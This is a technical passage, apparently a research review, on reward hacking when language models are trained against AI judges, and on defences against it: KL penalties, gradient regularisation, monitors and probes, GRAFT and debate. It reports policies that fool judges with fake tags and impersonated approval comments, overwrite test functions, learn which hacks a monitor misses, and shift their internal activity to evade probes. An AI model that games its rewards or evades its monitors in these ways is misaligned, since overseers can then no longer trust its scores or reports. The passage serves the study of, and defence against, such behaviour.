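A developer therefore needs a second measure that is not part of the reward. If the tasks have answer keys, this costs little more than generating the test answers. Otherwise, the cost depends on how small a decline the developer wants to detect. With 1,600 pass-or-fail answers, the standard error is at most 1.25 percentage points, so a five-point fall between two checks would be fairly clear. Grading each set with Claude Opus 4.6, at about 13 cents an answer, would cost about $213. Ten checks would cost about $2,100, a sixth of the price of scoring all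 96,000 training rollouts with the same model.

The second grader can share the training judge's weaknesses, so people should read some of the answers as well. At Lee's rate, having people grade one full set would cost about $1,100, and specialists would charge much more. Having them read only a few dozen answers costs little but could easily miss a small, gradual loss of accuracy.

### When a better judge repays its price

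If a small judge adds 5% to the compute for each training step and a large one adds 50%, a budget that covers 10,000 steps with the small judge covers 7,000 with the large one. The large judge provides more steps of useful training if the small one becomes unreliable before step 7,000 and the large one stays reliable for longer. Otherwise, the large judge is worth the extra compute only if the model learns more from each step.

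A small judge is often sensible early in training or on tasks with detailed rubrics. A judge that uses more compute makes sense when held-out quality has stopped rising but the current judge's score is still climbing. Developers should choose the new judge for its accuracy on the policy's latest answers, not its size. Testing judges takes comparatively little compute. In Lyu and colleagues' project, audits for exploitable flaws took about 12 of the 242 GPU-hours, on a smaller chip than the one used for training.

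Neither study directly tests which judge to choose for a given budget. Plesner and colleagues varied the judge but did not hold the total budget fixed. Wilhelm and Kao fixed the budget, but their main experiments used only one size of process reward model, and their tasks had answer keys. A better test would give several judges the same total budget, train until true quality falls under at least one of them, and measure that quality without another AI judge. The policies in both studies had at most 8 billion parameters, so the price at which a frontier developer should switch to a larger judge is mostly guesswork.

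## Changes to the reward, the update and the monitoring

After choosing a judge, a developer can still change how training uses its scores. The developer can constrain the policy update, make the reward harder to game, or monitor for hacking during training, all without going as far as debate, which sets a critic against the policy. Most of these methods reduce hacking in small experiments, and each has a known failure mode.

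### Staying close to the starting model

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how well this protects against reward hacking when an AI judge provides the reward. They trained Qwen2.5 policies on the GSM8K arithmetic problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The judge received the problem, the correct answer, and the policy's reasoning and answer, and gave a score from 1 to 5.

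Training without a KL penalty reduced the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Policies fooled the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. With the penalty, the same policy reached 55.5%.

The penalty protects the policy but can lower its score. When a program checked the answers, a smaller policy reached 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, have dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not measurably improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model.

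The penalty also does little against hacks that the starting model already produces occasionally. If the starting model hacks with probability $p$, a model that always hacks must diverge from it by at least $-\log p$. For a hack that appears once in a thousand answers, that is 6.9. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small models on programming problems with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and gave them write access to the tests. At that coefficient, the penalty for always using such a hack would be as low as 0.007 points, while the reward for passing the tests was 3 points. One of their models eventually hacked in 99.9% of its answers. A coefficient above 0.43 would make the penalty larger than the reward, but it would do the same for a correct solution that the model initially found once in a thousand attempts.

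### Stopping before quality falls

Early stopping means ending the run before true quality declines, or going back to a checkpoint from before the decline. It saves compute, but the developer can't tell from the judge's score when the decline begins. In Ackermann and colleagues' unregularised runs, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy on the test problems peaked early and then fell. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score would have meant keeping one of the least accurate.

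Huawei's *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 1,000 steps and kept the one with the best average on 15 public benchmarks. This was mainly to limit a late decline that was worse with ordinary answer checking than with the paper's rubrics. The selection relied on benchmarks with answer keys, which research reports and essays lack. The paper also reported its results on the same 15 benchmarks, so some of the score may come from picking a checkpoint that happened to do well on them.

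Ackermann and colleagues found a possible warning sign of reward hacking that needs no answer key. The size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the judge's average score changes as the policy's weights change, grew as hacking began. They caution that this sign could be misleading in a new setting, but it led them to a defence that acts on the gradient directly.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

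*Gradient regularisation* replaces the usual objective with

$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_{\phi} J(\phi)\rVert^{2}$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, $J$ is the average score from the judge, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the charge. Unlike the KL penalty, it lets the policy move as far from its starting point as training takes it, provided the reward there is fairly flat.

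The reasoning is that a trick often works only in a narrow form. Take the odd brackets away and the judge rejects the answer, whereas a policy that can do arithmetic may phrase a solution in many ways and still score well. If two similar answers also have similar true quality, a large jump between their scores must be a mistake by the judge. The team turns this into a lower bound on the error of the proxy reward:

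$$\text{excess loss}\;\ge\;2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^{2}\,P$$

The excess loss is how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. $P$ is the share of answer pairs that are similar but differ in score by more than $K$, and $L\delta$ is the most their true quality can differ. With $K=2$ and $L\delta=0.5$, the bound is about $0.13P$. Flatter regions contain fewer such pairs, so this source of error is smaller there. The argument that flatness reduces the number of these pairs assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete, so the case for using the method on language models depends on the experiments.

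The training program computes the gradient, moves the weights a small step along it, and computes the gradient again on the same rollouts. It uses the difference between the two gradients to find which way to move the weights to make the gradient smaller. In one experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became about 1% longer. The slowdown would be larger in a run that spends a larger share of its time on updates.

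The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after training with each kind of reward.

| Method | 0.5B policy, AI judge | 1.5B policy, AI judge | 0.5B policy, answer checker | 1.5B policy, answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

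The team also tried judges of different strengths, and found that a policy trained with gradient regularisation and a weaker judge could match one trained without it and with a stronger judge. This could save a developer compute, since a larger judge can add far more than 1% to the compute each step uses. But every judge here was given the correct answer, so its errors were mostly about formatting, where one would expect sharp peaks. The smaller policy still ended 15 points below the one trained with an answer checker.

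A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with gradient regularisation beat reference answers to open-ended instructions 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training preferences and judged the test answers, so any bias it has would inflate the results.

The method can fail when the judge rewards something wrong over a broad region. A judge that rewards flattery in any wording, for example, might create a wide plateau where a policy can vary its compliments without losing reward. The experiments did not show this failure, but they did not include a judge with that kind of bias.

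### Several reward models, or a newer one

An older idea is to score each answer with several reward models and use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. If the models make different mistakes, a bad answer has to exploit errors in all of them at once to score well. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in 2023 in a set-up modelled on that of Gao and colleagues, and found that they reduced overoptimisation and, together with a small KL penalty, prevented it. In the same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google found that ensembles worked better when their members came from different pre-training runs, but that policies could still exploit errors that all the members shared. In 2024, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind averaged the weights of several reward models into one, so that only one model has to be run.

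The benefit of a panel depends almost entirely on whether its judges make independent mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 30% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept only 2.7% of wrong answers, but if they share the same flaws, all three can accept as many as 30%. Zhou's panel of three judges from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, which suggests that language models share many flaws. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found the same with judges that look for cheating. Policies trained against a large Qwen judge cut its accuracy by 43%, and also cut the accuracy of three judges from other companies, which weren't used in the training, by 30% to 34%. A panel multiplies the compute needed for judging by the number of its members, and on this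 evidence it helps much less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

A developer can retrain one reward model on the policy's latest answers instead of adding more reward models. Paul Christiano and colleagues updated theirs during training in the 2017 work that established RLHF. By Gao and colleagues' formula, a policy whose gain would peak at 1.36 with one reward model could reach about 3.2 over the same distance if that distance were split into four equal stages, each with a new reward model.

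Each round needs fresh labels, which are expensive when people provide them and cheap when an AI model does. AI labels solve only part of the problem, though. Retraining a small reward model brings it back into line with the model that labels its data, but if the labelling model rates confident nonsense highly, every new version of the reward model will too.

### Rubrics that leave less to the judge

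*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from Huawei, uses a program to check some criteria so that the judge has fewer chances to err. The policy answers questions about images, and each question has its own list of criteria. Where a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a position in the picture, a language model only copies the relevant value from the response, and the program compares it with the target. The judge decides the remaining criteria, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing.

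In this design, the model that extracts a value from the policy's response never sees the target, since it might copy the target instead of what the policy wrote. Neither it nor the judge sees the image, since either might work out the answer itself and credit the policy with it. Finally, a response that fails any essential criterion gets no reward, so the policy can't make up for a wrong answer by doing well on other criteria.

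To test the design, the team built 1,000 bad responses and counted how often the scoring gave them credit they did not deserve.

| Scoring set-up | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Scorer also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Scorer also sees the targets | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
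| Judge instead of program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

A developer who looked only at ordinary responses would have picked the last set-up, which is one of the easiest to fool. The differences are modest, but training repeats them thousands of times. Their effect also depends on how often the policy writes such responses, which an audit of exposure would have to measure.

Training with these rubrics raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter model on the 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Training with ordinary answer checking raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4. The frontier models that wrote the rubrics aren't updated during training, so any criterion they omitted stays missing. The scorer also still credits 18% of the responses written to fool it, so a capable policy has many ways left to exploit it.

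### Penalising what a monitor catches

A monitor reads rollouts during training and flags suspected hacks, and the developer then subtracts reward from the flagged rollouts or drops them. Wong and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with Qwen3-4B, running every experiment ten times. They built three environments with loopholes:

- In the coding environment, the policy could overwrite the function that runs the tests.
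- In the medical environment, patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and the policy earned half marks for agreeing with a wrong one.
- In the biography environment, the reward rose with the number of facts, so the policy could gain more by inventing details than it lost in accuracy.

One monitor was an AI judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity instead of its text. The team set both to raise false alarms on about 5% of honest answers.

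In the coding environment, most runs still ended in hacking when the team subtracted reward for each flag. The team then simulated monitors that made errors at random. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real monitors, including real ones that had been more accurate before training.

A successful hack earns 3.5 points, an honest program that compiles but fails earns 0.5, and a flag costs 3. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, hacking earns $3.5-0.9\times3=0.8$ points on average. Honest work with a 35% success rate earns $0.5+0.35\times3-0.1\times3=1.25$, so training favors honest work. But a real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern, and the policy can learn to write mainly the hacks that the monitor misses. Few of its hacks are then flagged, and hacking earns nearly the full 3.5 points.

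The policies found such patterns in both monitors. With the judge as the monitor, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single trick explains its failure. With the probe, the policies first wrote hacks that it already tended to miss. Later their internal activity changed so that the probe missed still more, although their only feedback was the lost reward.

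The same arithmetic explains why hacking is more common on harder problems. If the honest success rate falls to 20%, honest work also earns 0.8, so the simulated monitor no longer gives it the higher reward. The policy started with a success rate of about 20% on the standard problems, and all ten unmonitored runs on them ended in hacking. On an easier set, where it started at 49%, six in ten runs ended in hacking, and the hacking began about 70 steps later. Lyu and colleagues likewise saw tricks spread on hard problems but not on easy ones.

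Heavier penalties and more sensitive thresholds suppressed hacking better, even though they mistakenly penalized honest answers more often. The team tried false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% for the probe, and recommends accepting a high rate to catch more hacks. But when the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score for hacking and carried twice the weight of a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers that did not trigger the monitor.

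For the other two environments, the team used a more sensitive threshold and easier problems. They also either used a stronger judge or, for the probe, dropped the flagged rollouts.

| Environment | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Reward penalty from the probe or the judge | Most runs still hacked |
| Coding | Dropping rollouts that the probe flagged | Internal activity did not shift, but hacks the probe missed still spread |
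| Coding | Probe trained on three runs that had hacked | No hacking when the team repeated those three runs; little on new runs, but internal activity shifted |
| Medical | Plain probe penalty | No reduction |
| Medical | Improved probe | Hacking 22.4 points lower, performance 1.2 points lower |
| Medical | Improved judge | Hacking 23.2 points lower, performance unchanged |
| Biography | Improved probe | Hacking 9 points lower |
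| Biography | Plain judge penalty | No reduction |
| Biography | Improved judge | Hacking 86.2 points lower |

The reductions are relative to training without a monitor. The biography probe did badly because it caught only about 30% of the facts the policy invented, compared with 68% of the invented facts in its own training data. Choosing the stronger judge in advance would also have been hard. Four judges performed about equally before training, but policies trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of coding problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained under the Qwen judge.

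The policies in these experiments answered without writing out their reasoning first. When a model does write out its reasoning, monitoring it can help, because it often shows what the model is about to do. But Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that rewarding a model for reasoning that shows no sign of misbehavior can teach it to hide its intent.

### Reading the policy's internal activity

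A probe needs examples of misbehavior to train on. Wu and Tang avoid this need with *representation engineering*, which looks for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to general ideas. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In each pair, one sentence describes gaming a measure, such as closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the other describes doing the job. The average difference in the model's activity over 60 pairs gave a "shortcut" direction, which correctly sorted all 20 remaining pairs.

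During training, each rollout gets a score $z$ for how far its activity lies along this direction compared with the rest of its group. If $z$ is above zero, the reward $r$ becomes

$$r'=r\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z}}\right)$$

before the program computes the advantages. With $\alpha=1$ and $z=1$, a hack worth 3.5 points still earns 0.94, which is more than the 0.5 for an honest program that fails. With $\alpha=2$ it earns −1.6. This probably explains why raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 cut one model's hacking rate from 84.0% to 24.9%.

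| Model | Hacking, no defence | Hacking, penalty from an AI judge | Hacking, shortcut signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 99.9% | 31.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 78.9% | 23.6% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 79.0% | not tested | 18.1% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 75.2% | not tested | 16.0% |

The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, with a general instruction to look for attempts to exploit the evaluator. With the shortcut signal, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the test problems honestly, compared with 1.2% without any defence. In an environment without the loophole, the signal barely lowered the solve rate, from 15.2% to 15.0%. The signal takes little computation, since the policy produces its internal activity anyway.

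It is doubtful whether the signal would survive a longer run. Wu and Tang found that training hardly moved the shortcut direction, but they tested only models that had not been trained against the signal. Wong and colleagues found that losing reward was enough to make a policy's activity drift away from a probe, and the same could happen here if training continued past Wu and Tang's 200 steps. Wu and Tang also acknowledge that removing the write access would be simpler in their environment.

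### Confining the hack to removable weights

Under all these penalties, a hack the monitor misses keeps its full reward while the hacks it catches lose theirs, so training selects for evasion. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog published it in October 2026. Most of the team worked through MATS, a research training programme, and one member was at Anthropic.

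Their method, GRAFT, lets the policy hack and collect the reward, as inoculation prompting does, but controls which weights change as a result. The developer adds two small sets of new weights, called "retain" and "forget", to a frozen model. Ordinary rollouts update both sets, while rollouts that the monitor flags update only the forget set, at double strength. After training, the developer deletes the forget set. To keep the model working without it, training also includes some tasks with only the retain set switched on, preferably tasks that offer no way to cheat.

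The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), reports the tests. Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and returned both its solution and the function that checks it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by removing the rule against using a number twice, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor caught only the first kind of cheating.

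With a reward penalty, the policy stopped using the first trick but used the second in about 26% of its answers. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking. Under GRAFT, the policy used the first trick in up to 38% of rollouts during training. After the researchers deleted the forget weights, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the task that allowed no cheating, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When the researchers trained both sets of weights on everything and then deleted one set, the model still hacked about 22% of the time, so the monitor's flags contributed to the reduction.

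The hacks that the monitor couldn't detect never became common in this experiment, probably because of how GRPO computes advantage. If many rollouts in a group already earn full reward with the first trick, a rollout that uses another trick scores no higher and gets little or no advantage.

A test on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Half of the training solutions were hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those hacks. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, whereas the untrained model cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, most of the methods they compared kept cheating below about 5%, so there was little difference between them. Each result comes from a single training run.

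GRAFT often teaches the intended task less well than a penalty does, partly because useful skills can end up in the weights that the developer deletes. If the policy starts hacking in every rollout, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. The method also fails when what the forget weights learn from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with simple blind spots, so nobody yet knows how GRAFT behaves when the monitor is an AI judge.

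### Why Qwen's coding agents needed several rewards

Qwen's developers combined several of these defences. *The Verification Horizon* describes four kinds of reward for coding agents. The team introduced each one because the others did not work for some class of task.

When agents are trained to repair bugs in existing software, the reward comes from tests. Some tests check something other than what the instructions ask for, and some instructions are too vague to follow, so an AI judge filters out bad tasks before training. The judge was good at spotting vague instructions but noticeably less reliable at telling whether tests matched the instructions. Filtering doesn't stop agents from passing good tests by cheating. In one analysis, agents retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of rollouts, and those rollouts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall.

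The team therefore added a monitor that reads the agent's commands and penalises suspicious ones. At intervals during training, an AI reviewer checks recent rollouts for new tricks and adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. This applies retraining during the run to the monitor instead of the reward model. The table gives averages over three bug-repair benchmarks.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
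|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a flagged hack | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a flagged hack | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points while the agents apparently got much better, so a developer who compared only the totals would have rejected the better model. The improvement is uncertain because the team counted hacks with the same monitor it trained against. Any trick the monitor missed would count as honest work in both columns, and Wong and colleagues' results suggest that training against a monitor makes such tricks more common. The regular search for new tricks should limit this, but an independent check would be more convincing.

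Tests can't show whether a web page looks right, so the team wrote checklists averaging 26 items and had a judge apply them to the code and screenshots. Policies then learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team replaced this judge with one that looks at the code and at recordings of the page in use. To make the recordings, one model plans a series of clicks and entries, and a browser carries them out. Policies trained with the new judge scored higher on test tasks, and their output stayed about the same length.

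Real users want things that no checklist covers, so the third source of reward is their replies. The team collected 125,528 sessions between its company's engineers and a coding assistant. Of the users' replies after the opening request, 20.0% were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. The team trained the policy directly on the recorded sessions rather than training a reward model on the replies, because a stronger policy would exploit the reward model. An AI judge still decides whether a reply such as "no, revert it" counts as negative. But it judges sessions that have already ended, so the policy cannot adapt its answers to the judge's weaknesses as it would in a live loop.

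For very long projects, the specification leaves most details open and even the test suite is hard to write, so an AI agent assesses the finished program against the specification over several rounds. The team describes the agent as only an approximate verifier, but using it to select training examples worked better than choosing them at random.

These experiences support the team's claim that developers have to keep rebuilding their rewards, at least for coding. Each repair required people to notice a new failure and design a fix for it. The evidence for the other defences comes from smaller models or shorter runs.

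| Defence | Best evidence | Scale tested | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Ackermann and colleagues: accuracy under an AI judge 55.5%, against 1.9% without it | 1.5B policy | Slows good changes as well; barely deters hacks the model already produces |
| Early stopping | *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*: avoided a late decline by choosing checkpoints on 15 benchmarks | 30B policy | Needs a true measure of quality |
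| Gradient regularisation | Ackermann and colleagues: accuracy under an AI judge 67.8% | Policies up to 3B | May settle on a wrong answer that the judge rewards over a broad region |
| Ensembles | Coste and colleagues: no overoptimisation when combined with a small KL penalty | Small language models | Members share errors |
| Retraining the reward model | Gao and colleagues' formula implies a higher peak | Estimate only | Repeats the labelling model's biases |
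| Hardened rubrics | *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*: up to 1.7 points above answer checking | 30B policy | Still credited 18% of responses written to fool it |
| Fixed monitor | Wong and colleagues: invented facts down 86.2 points with a strong judge | 4B policy | Policies learn which hacks it misses |
| Monitor updated during training | *The Verification Horizon*: flagged successful hacks down from 28.6% to 0.6% | A Qwen-Turbo model | The same monitor did the counting |
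| Internal shortcut signal | Wu and Tang: hacking down from 75.2% to 16.0% | Policies of 3B to 8B | Activity may drift away from the signal |
| Removable weights (GRAFT) | Ward and colleagues: almost no hacking, including kinds the monitor missed | 8B in reinforcement learning, 32B in fine-tuning | Can lose useful skills; untested with AI judges as monitors in reinforcement learning |

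## Training against an adversarial critic

Most of these defences work until the policy finds a way around them, and then people have to repair them. Debate is meant to avoid this by using the policy as its own critic. One copy of the model proposes a solution, a second copy argues that it is wrong, and a weaker judge reads both and accepts or rejects the solution. Training rewards the first copy for an acceptance and the second for a rejection.

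Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this training method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their version, two agents take turns making short statements, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. OpenAI explained that when the full reasoning is too long to show the judge, the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a claim simple enough to judge directly.

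The proposal drew on complexity theory. As *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) summarises it, a judge with limited computing time could settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters played perfectly. PSPACE is a very large class that includes finding the winner of many two-player games. Real debaters do not play perfectly. Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can split a claim into parts and hide the flaw in one that nobody can refute in a reasonable time.

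*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions, and the judge became more accurate. But it assigned the sides, so one debater always had to defend a wrong answer. Debate can improve a policy's own answers only if the policy chooses which answer to defend.

### Two rewards that sum to one

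Kenton and colleagues used a short form of debate with one solution and one critique. The solver's reward is the judge's average vote, as in the RLAIF baseline, and the critic's reward is one minus that. Both roles use the same weights and differ only in their prompts.

Suppose the judge accepts a share $t$ of correct solutions and a share $f$ of wrong ones. A correct solution then earns the solver $t-f$ more expected reward than a wrong one. If a judge working alone accepts 95% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.35. A critic that exposes errors might lower these rates to 90% and 30%, which would raise the difference to 0.60.

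In ordinary RLAIF, the policy gets better at writing convincing wrong solutions while the judge stays the same, so $f$ rises. In debate, the critic improves along with the solver. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts this.

Debate training works only if the policy learns to find errors about as fast as it learns to hide them, and if the judge can tell a sound objection from a bluff. Both copies of the policy must also be trying to win. Copies of a model that was already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so the DeepMind team recommends starting debate training before a model becomes misaligned.

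### Debate on competition mathematics

The DeepMind experiment, published in August 2026, compared debate with the simple RLAIF loop described at the start. The judge, a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it. The researchers used the true answers to measure accuracy. They used them as the reward only in a separate RLVR run, which showed roughly how well the policy could do.

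They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

$$\text{MCC}=(t-f)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{S(1-S)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of all solutions that are correct, $S$ is the share that the judge accepts, and $t-f$ is the value of being right, as above. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.61. If it later accepts 69 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones, the pass rate rises from 72% to 93%, but the MCC falls to 0.33.

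Something similar happened without a critic. The reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily and accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy had learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained these comments, and by 60%, almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

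In one of these problems, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The policy's solution counted only the orders in which letter 9 comes first after lunch and gave 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have already typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The real judge accepted the solution, which also described an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who approved, and included the words "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win."

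Tricks like this spread easily because they work on almost any problem. When the team trained on only a fifth of the data, learning from true answers generalised much worse to new problems, while learning to please the judge was less affected. The researchers conclude that hacking a judge generalises more easily than mathematics does.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy rose more slowly, levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and stayed near its peak.

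| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx0.45$$

This percentage is imprecise because the gap is small and its upper end comes from a single run. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation assumes repeated attempts at the same problem are independent.

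Debate's ability to stay near its peak accuracy matters more than its two-point advantage at the peak. The researchers used the true answers to find each run's best step, including the one where the judge alone reached 72.6%. A developer without those answers couldn't tell when to stop. With debate, stopping late reduced accuracy only slightly in these runs.

### Weaker judges and other formats

The team also tried debate with its weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and could write only a short response. Adding a critic helped this judge, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped further. With both, the policy was nearly as accurate as with the standard judge and a single critique. The solver's reply had not helped the standard judge in preliminary tests.

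That result is encouraging for supervising stronger models, but the arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations. The solver's reply may have helped mainly by countering false claims the critic had learned to make in training.

Some simpler changes made the results worse. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one. The policy hacked this judge faster than the one that scored solutions separately, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. In another, the solver had to write short numbered steps that would be easy to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, possibly because the policy learned the format instead of the mathematics.

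Kenton and colleagues also tried a critic that didn't learn during training. It did no better than having no critic, and they conclude that training the critic alongside the solver is essential.

### The critic hacks the judge too

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques. It soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored long arguments, and accuracy collapsed. The critic also has the advantage of adapting its argument to a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for any possible attack.

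The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and subtracted reward for going over. The critic's private reasoning had no such limit. All three limits kept training stable, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

Under these limits, the critic often made useful objections. In one problem, the solver had to minimise a product and based its answer on a value that no positive numbers could produce. The critic pointed out the error in fewer than 100 words, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the solution. In another case, the critic made up an objection to a correct solution, and the judge dismissed it.

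The team told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did later, because conceding earned no reward. It ended up nitpicking in the same style as a critic told to attack. A solver told to give a convincing wrong answer also came to ignore its instructions during training. It eventually reached about the usual peak accuracy, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

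Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue one side whatever the truth. They can tolerate some dishonesty from it because the deployed model gives only the solver's first answer. But the critic and solver share weights, so training has also rewarded the deployed model for bluffing. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that rewarding cheating in one setting can lead to misconduct in others. The DeepMind experiments measured accuracy and the judge's reliability, so they don't show whether something similar happens here.

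The 150-word limit that stops bluffs can also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. This would matter more for a long program or research report than for a contest problem.

### The compute price

Debate slows the solver's learning because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and used half of each batch to train the critic. If progress were proportional to the learning rate and the solver's share of each batch, the solver would learn an eighth as much per step. This is a rough estimate, but debate did need more steps to reach its peak.

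Each step also requires more generation. Suppose the policy writes eight responses whenever it trains one of the roles. To train the solver, it writes eight solutions and a critique of each. To train the critic, it writes one solution and eight critiques of it. That makes 25 outputs for every eight training solutions, while ordinary RLAIF needs only eight. If critiques and their private reasoning are as long as solutions, this is about three times as much generation per training solution. The judge also has to make twice as many judgments.

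Separate weights for the solver and critic would stop the two roles from interfering with each other's learning, but would double the memory needed. The experiment compared the methods by training step, so it doesn't show which would do better on a fixed compute budget. Debate is most likely to be worthwhile when the policy would otherwise hack the judge long before the compute budget ran out. Ordinary RLAIF might work better in a short run.

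### Why other experiments disagree

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and emphasised a less encouraging result. Their policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, solved problems from MATH, an older set of competition questions, and a much weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged the debates. Debate improved the solver's accuracy more than training on the judge alone did. But the critic also learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were correct. In debates with four turns, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

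The solver can improve under such a judge as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, the expected reward is 0.20 higher for a correct solution. A critic that made the judge reject everything would reduce that difference to zero.

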